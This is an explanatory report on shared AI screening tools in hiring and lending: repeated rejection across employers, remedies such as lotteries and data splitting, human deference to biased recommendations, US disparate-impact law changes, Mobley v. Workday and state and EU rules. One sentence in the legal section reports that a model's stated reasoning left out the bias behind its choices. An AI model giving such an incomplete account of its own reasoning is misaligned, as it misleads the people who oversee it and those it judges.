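A firm can also hold the lottery where the model is least certain, instead of around the cut-off. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different halves of the data. Anyone selected by all 11 versions got a place, and the others entered a draw with odds that depended on how many versions had selected them. For one type of model, this method raffled 32% of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. Raffling the same number of places around the cut-off lowered the success rate to 63.7%.

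### Models that make different mistakes

Lotteries spread out a model's mistakes without correcting them. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether firms that share a dataset can train models that won't all misjudge the same person, and prove that the answer depends on where the mistake comes from.

Training usually involves some random choices. If a mistake about an applicant comes from those choices, training again with new ones may correct it. Let q be the chance that a single model misjudges her, and let ρ be the highest chance that a prediction about any one person changes when the data is replaced but the random choices stay the same. If q is below one half, the chance that k models trained on the same data all misjudge her is at most

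(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets the firms might have collected. With a q of 5% and a ρ of 1%, the limit for four models is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and it applies to at least 90% of datasets.

Retraining a model on the same data doesn't fix a mistake that comes from the data. Suppose one in 1,000 good accountants has a Nigerian qualification. A shared dataset of 1,000 good accountants has a 37% chance of including none of them, and then every model trained on it may reject them all. To lower that chance to 1%, the dataset would need about 4,600 good accountants. The amount of data needed rises with the logarithm of the protection wanted, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this.

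Firms can also divide the training data between them. Suppose a model trained on all of it wrongly rejects a certain applicant 10% of the time, and a model trained on half wrongly rejects her 15% of the time. Her chance of being wrongly rejected by two firms is 10% if they share the first model, but 2.25% if each trains its own model on a separate half. But each firm makes more mistakes this way, so neither has much reason to agree unless the other does or a regulator requires it.

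Cohen and colleagues consider splitting the data more practical than retraining, because keeping ρ low takes a lot of data. They prove their results for models that make yes-or-no decisions and leave open what happens when firms build on the same pretrained model, as is usual with language models. Training methods that preserve variety, such as Soft Preference Learning, make one model's answers more varied but don't prevent several models from making the same mistake.

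### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four of the candidates were qualified men with CVs of similar quality, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth was clearly unqualified.

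The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its bias. In the moderate version, the bias matched what they had measured in three embedding models, or was the same size in the opposite direction. In the severe version, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. Because participants had to pick three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always chose more from one group than from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the White candidates and how often people did, across 1,526 decisions:

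| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

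People copied moderate bias in the model's hiring recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but the differences between individual conditions were not significant.

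The design probably exaggerates how far recruiters would defer to AI. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the recommendation. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring. Some may have paid little attention, since participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials. The researchers excluded those trials. Still, recruiters normally have to choose between similar candidates under time pressure when screening, and a small bias has the most influence on those choices.

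The Danish recruiters did better. For jobs where they looked at the recommender's list, women's ratio was 0.71 among its top candidates, 0.79 among the listed people they contacted, and 0.88 among those they found afterwards in their own searches. Among everyone they contacted for these jobs, it was 0.85.

The 0.85 is also higher than the 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are fairer than either alone. The comparison with recruiters who skipped the list is weak evidence, because recruiters decided for themselves when to look at it, partly according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The rise from 0.71 to 0.85 is more convincing because it compares choices for the same jobs. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the company doesn't know who was eventually hired.

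The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. The recruiters were professionals who ran their own searches and could not see a candidate's sex in the results, while Wilson and colleagues' participants saw only five candidates, with the AI's assessment beside them. Review may therefore work better when reviewers have to look for candidates themselves. A more accurate tool won't necessarily help. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse with one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

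Reviewers also have limited time, so it matters which decisions they check. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that estimates how strongly bias affected each decision and puts the worst cases first. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions at random or by the candidate's group. Measuring this required knowing who had been harmed, which no employer knows. Even when the method finds the right cases, a reviewer who defers to the AI will confirm its mistakes.

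### When remedies conflict

Equal selection rates don't prevent systemic rejection. Suppose two firms each interview 50 of the same 100 men and 50 of the same 100 women. The impact ratio is 1 at both firms. If they choose the same people, 100 applicants get no interview, but if their choices don't overlap, everyone gets one.

In a study pymetrics paid for, outside researchers found that the company had built the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact. Yet in large-scale pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that more people than expected were rejected everywhere.

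Making each model more accurate may not help either. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that most improvements to individual models did not significantly reduce the number of people whom every model failed. For example, if five firms each wrongly reject 20 of the same 100 good applicants, one firm could halve its error rate by correcting ten mistakes about people whom the other four accept, and the number rejected by all five would not change.

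Remedies for systemic rejection can make treatment less consistent. In a lottery with even odds, two identical applications get different results half the time. A paired audit would find many such differences, and the auditor would have to check whether they favoured one group overall. Applicants may also object. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers think it unfair for a person's result to depend on which of several equally good models a firm happened to use. Those researchers would rather make the models agree, or have them make no prediction about people they disagree on. Jain and colleagues also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant's case should be judged separately.

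This disagreement is partly about whether one employer or many are making the decision. A single employer that treats identical applicants differently looks arbitrary. But if ten employers all judge applicants the same way, one mistake can keep a person out of ten jobs. A partial lottery is easiest to defend when scores are too close to justify a firm distinction, since a strict ranking of those applicants is already somewhat arbitrary.

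Hiding identity can conflict with measuring bias. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their sex in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer it from first names. In a test, this method gave an answer for 94.5% of people and was almost always right. Names are a much poorer guide to race and don't indicate disability. An employer can avoid the conflict by asking applicants for this information and storing it where neither the model nor the recruiter can access it, although many applicants may prefer not to answer.

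## What does the law require, and of whom?

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* is using a neutral rule that excludes one protected group more than others without a good enough reason, even if the effect is unintended. Hiding applicants' sex from recruiters, as Jobindex does, helps protect an employer against claims of disparate treatment but not disparate impact.

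The law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281* gives an example of disparate impact: an employer requires a high-school diploma when some groups are less likely to have one. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power. In 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, as Greenberg Traurig explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

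Take the earlier example of a screener that marks down gaps in employment and so selects fewer women. A claim under Title VII would go through three steps:

1. A rejected woman shows that the tool causes a significant gap between the sexes.
2. The employer can defend the tool by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. She can still win if the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked as well.

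If she could not claim disparate impact, she would have to prove that the employer penalized the gaps to exclude women. With a language model, there may be no evidence of that intent, because nobody wrote the rule. The model's reasoning may not help her, because it can leave out the bias, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

The ban on disparate treatment protects everyone. In Ames v. Ohio (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't need stronger evidence of discrimination than anyone else. Models that favour women or Black applicants, as most of the recent ones did in interview tests, therefore carry a legal risk too. An employer also can't add points to one group's scores, because the 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid adjusting test scores by race or sex.

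### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. The EEOC followed in May, when its chair, Andrea Lucas, announced that it would no longer investigate or sue over neutral practices with unequal outcomes, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

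The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that this kind of liability violates the Constitution because it pushes employers to use race to rebalance outcomes. It describes the theory as treating a difference in outcomes as a sign of unlawful discrimination, but leaves out the second step, in which an employer with a well-founded test can win despite the difference. Still, the worry about rebalancing has some basis, because proving that a test predicts job performance is expensive and an employer might find it cheaper to make the selection rates equal.

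In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the long-standing guidelines on disparate impact "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", FindLaw reports. Under the opinion, selection procedures would also be presumed job-related unless they have "no plausible job-relatedness". Former employment officials replied that the Supreme Court has applied both halves of Title VII for decades without finding a conflict, and that the department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises the exchange.

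Under that presumption, an employer could defend using a language model to screen CVs without ever checking whether it picks good workers. Almost any tool that compares CVs with job descriptions is plausibly job-related, even one that overlooks most missing qualifications, as MiniMax-M3 did.

The EEOC also plans to rescind much of the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. It called the reports unnecessary for enforcing the law and potentially unconstitutional, according to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The reports cover only employees, so they cannot show how a screener treated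 applicants, but they can help investigators decide where to look.

The executive order on disparate impact does not repeal Title VII, which only Congress can do, and individuals can still sue for disparate impact. State laws also remain, although the order told the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides them, as the National Association of Realtors notes in *Executive order targets disparate impact liability*.

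### Lending after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. For decades, the regulation that implements it included an "effects test" for disparate impact, under which a practice could be unlawful because of its results. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate impact, according to its page *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The change took effect on 21 July. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intent, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

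Two non-profit groups and two companies sued in May 2026. One of the companies, BLDS, analyses data for banks and government agencies. The plaintiffs argue that the Act itself permits disparate-impact claims, so the bureau had no authority to abolish them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact.

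The rule affects the two main problems in lending differently. A lender that gave a model the percentage of minority residents in an applicant's neighbourhood, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their experiment, would find it hard to call its system neutral. But the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied harm minority applicants without anyone using race. A lender that applies the same unreliable score to everybody has no discriminatory intent, so it does not break the new rule. Home loan applicants have some further protection because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but that Act does not cover credit cards or car loans.

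Lenders must still give applicants their reasons for refusing credit, but a separate CFPB rule of May 2026 dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Agarwal and colleagues could compare models' reasons with lenders' reasons only because mortgage lenders report theirs. Researchers won't be able to use the small-business data to make the same comparison.

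### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of disparate impact in AI hiring is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to the trade publication HR Dive, he said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's recruiting tools and had been rejected every time. He said the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that the decisions were automated.

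Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, so Mobley had to explain why employment law should apply to it. Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it recruited candidates. She accepted that it could be the employers' *agent*, since they had plausibly given its software the task of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The EEOC, which no longer brings such cases itself, had supported Mobley.

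Under the agent theory, a company that makes spreadsheet software is not liable when an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and reject the oldest. Lin distinguishes software that only carries out an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision.

In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over since September 2020 whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets out the main objections and her answers:

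- **Workday said that it doesn't recommend anyone.** Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in a CV with those in the advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation.
- **Workday said that its tools work differently at each employer.** Lin replied that statistics could still show a net effect of one shared system, even if some employers showed no gap.
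- **Workday said that some applicants were unqualified.** Lin held that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants need not show that they would have got the job. Their qualifications may still affect any damages.
- **Workday said that the group could include hundreds of millions of people.** It reported that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

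This standard was easy to meet. The only immediate effect was that potential members would be notified of the case, and Lin made no finding that the software discriminates.

Her second answer also fits poorly with the pymetrics data, in which the overall figures were acceptable despite large gaps at individual positions. A net figure for all employers would help the plaintiffs only if the software disadvantages older people fairly consistently.

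In March 2026, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination allows job applicants, not just employees, to bring disparate-impact claims. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but a higher court could still reverse it later.

In May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it and used the results. A vendor can therefore test its product thoroughly and still withhold the results from the people the product screened.

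Lin's June ruling widened the case by allowing claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even from people who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Under that law, a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that software can infer poor health from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. She rejected a newly added claim of bias against Asian Americans and an argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools on its own applicants, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

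On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias. They also note that Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a possible signal of his race. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools assess qualifications, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A signal of race can help or hurt an applicant. The language models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates linked to Morehouse, though Workday's tools are different systems.

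Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, one against the proposed classes and one asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. They concern three features:

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares a CV with a job posting |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits a vacancy |
| Fetch | Finds past applicants for recruiters |

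All three tools match, score or retrieve applications and don't write text, so they are not generative as described, although a language model could do the matching. Workday argues that two different companies built them with different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

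The lack of an age analysis is the most serious of these points, since the collective exists to prove an effect on people over 40. Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute for age. Without that or something similar, the plaintiffs can describe a shared system but can't measure its effect on older applicants.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs were rejected or heard nothing both at 112 employers that used one of the features and at nearly 500 that did not. This is limited evidence about the features' effect, because rejection is the usual result everywhere. A Workday witness testified that its software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Finding out whether the features matter would require comparing how often similar applicants succeeded with and without them.

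The same caution applies to Mobley's own record. If each application had an independent 7.6% chance of an offer, all 100 would fail about once in 2,700 cases. But if his chance was 2% for the jobs he applied for, all 100 would fail 13% of the time. Fast rejections don't prove that AI rejected him, because an employer's simple filter, such as a question about a required licence, can also reject people instantly.

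A hearing on both filings is due on 9 March 2027. Much depends on whether Lin still regards the software as one system. The plaintiffs have to show that applicants at hundreds of companies faced essentially the same screener, while Workday has to show that each employer's choices made it a different screener.

### City, state and European rules

Disparate-impact law works after the event, when someone who suspects discrimination sues. Several newer rules require employers or vendors to act beforehand:

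| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | A yearly independent audit, published impact ratios by sex and race, and notice to candidates |
| Illinois, from January 2026 | Employers | No AI that has a discriminatory effect, no postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, and notice to applicants |
| California, from October 2025 | Employers and their agents | Existing discrimination rules apply to automated tools, and employers keep records for four years |
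| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Developers and users of AI for hiring, lending and other major decisions | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, impact assessments, and a chance to appeal |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Suitable data, checks for bias, human oversight, and monitoring |

New York's law is the most specific about measurement, but it sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, although Bone and colleagues found the largest differences between age groups. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs do.

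Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but they are unlikely to deter employers if nobody checks for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

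Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state. But it does not require testing, and employers were already generally responsible for the selection tools they used, so its main effect may be to discourage them from blaming the software.

Colorado's law was the broadest of the state measures when it passed in 2024. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they considered changes, so the original text is not a reliable guide to current duties.

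The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that supply such software, which the Act calls providers, must use training and test data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases likely to lead to discrimination. Employers and lenders must assign trained people to oversee the software and tell applicants that they are using it. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV screener can become a provider and take on the provider's duties as well.

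These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so employers and banks need to check the amended timetable.

None of these rules cover the accountant in Leeds, but Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans *indirect discrimination*, the British equivalent of disparate impact, on grounds that include nationality and national origin. She would have to show that the screener puts people of her nationality or origin at a particular disadvantage, and the employer could then try to justify using it. To make her case, she would need to know how the screener treats other Nigerian applicants, and she has no easy way to find out.

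### What falls outside the rules

The law gives the least protection to customers whom a synthetic panel misdescribes. The panel makes no decisions about individuals, and the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include market research. A company that wrongly concludes from such a panel that older people don't want a product can stop making it without breaking any of these rules. Discrimination law may apply if the panel's answers lead to different credit terms or job advertisements for protected groups, but the unlawful act would be the lending or the advertising.

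The law partly covers poor performance in a language or dialect. The EU AI Act goes furthest, requiring suppliers to consider the setting in which people will use a system and, where appropriate, to state how well it performs for particular groups. But it sets no minimum accuracy for Yoruba or any other language. In the United States, an applicant could argue that errors with an accent amount to discrimination by national origin, but would usually need statistics for the group. New York's broad racial categories would not reveal the problem. A tool could misjudge Nigerian accents badly while its figures for Black applicants as a whole looked normal.

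Disability law is better suited to such errors because it doesn't depend only on comparing groups. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars tests that screen out an individual because of a disability unless the tests are job-related, and it requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. Someone who stammers could ask for a written interview instead of one that software transcribes, but only if they know about the software beforehand.

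No rule described here directly limits how many employers may reject the same person. If a screening tool shared by several employers makes the same mistake about people of every race, sex and age, discrimination law gives those people no claim. Private employers in the United States can generally reject an applicant for any reason that isn't unlawful, even a bad one.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see their credit reports and dispute errors, and a correction then reaches every lender that uses the record. This helps someone whose report still shows a paid debt as owed, but it does little for a person who has an accurate report with a limited credit history, or whose documents a language model misreads.

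The agent theory in Mobley's case comes closest to reaching a vendor whose software affects many employers, but it still relies on a comparison between groups. The plaintiffs must show that people over 40 do worse, and nobody has to work out whether the software turned the same people away everywhere. The records needed to work that out may exist, because Workday's lawyers told the court that the company can see which customers have enabled its AI features and, with those customers' consent, what score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Linking the scores across employers would show how often the same applicants scored badly at each one, but no regulator currently requires vendors to report this.
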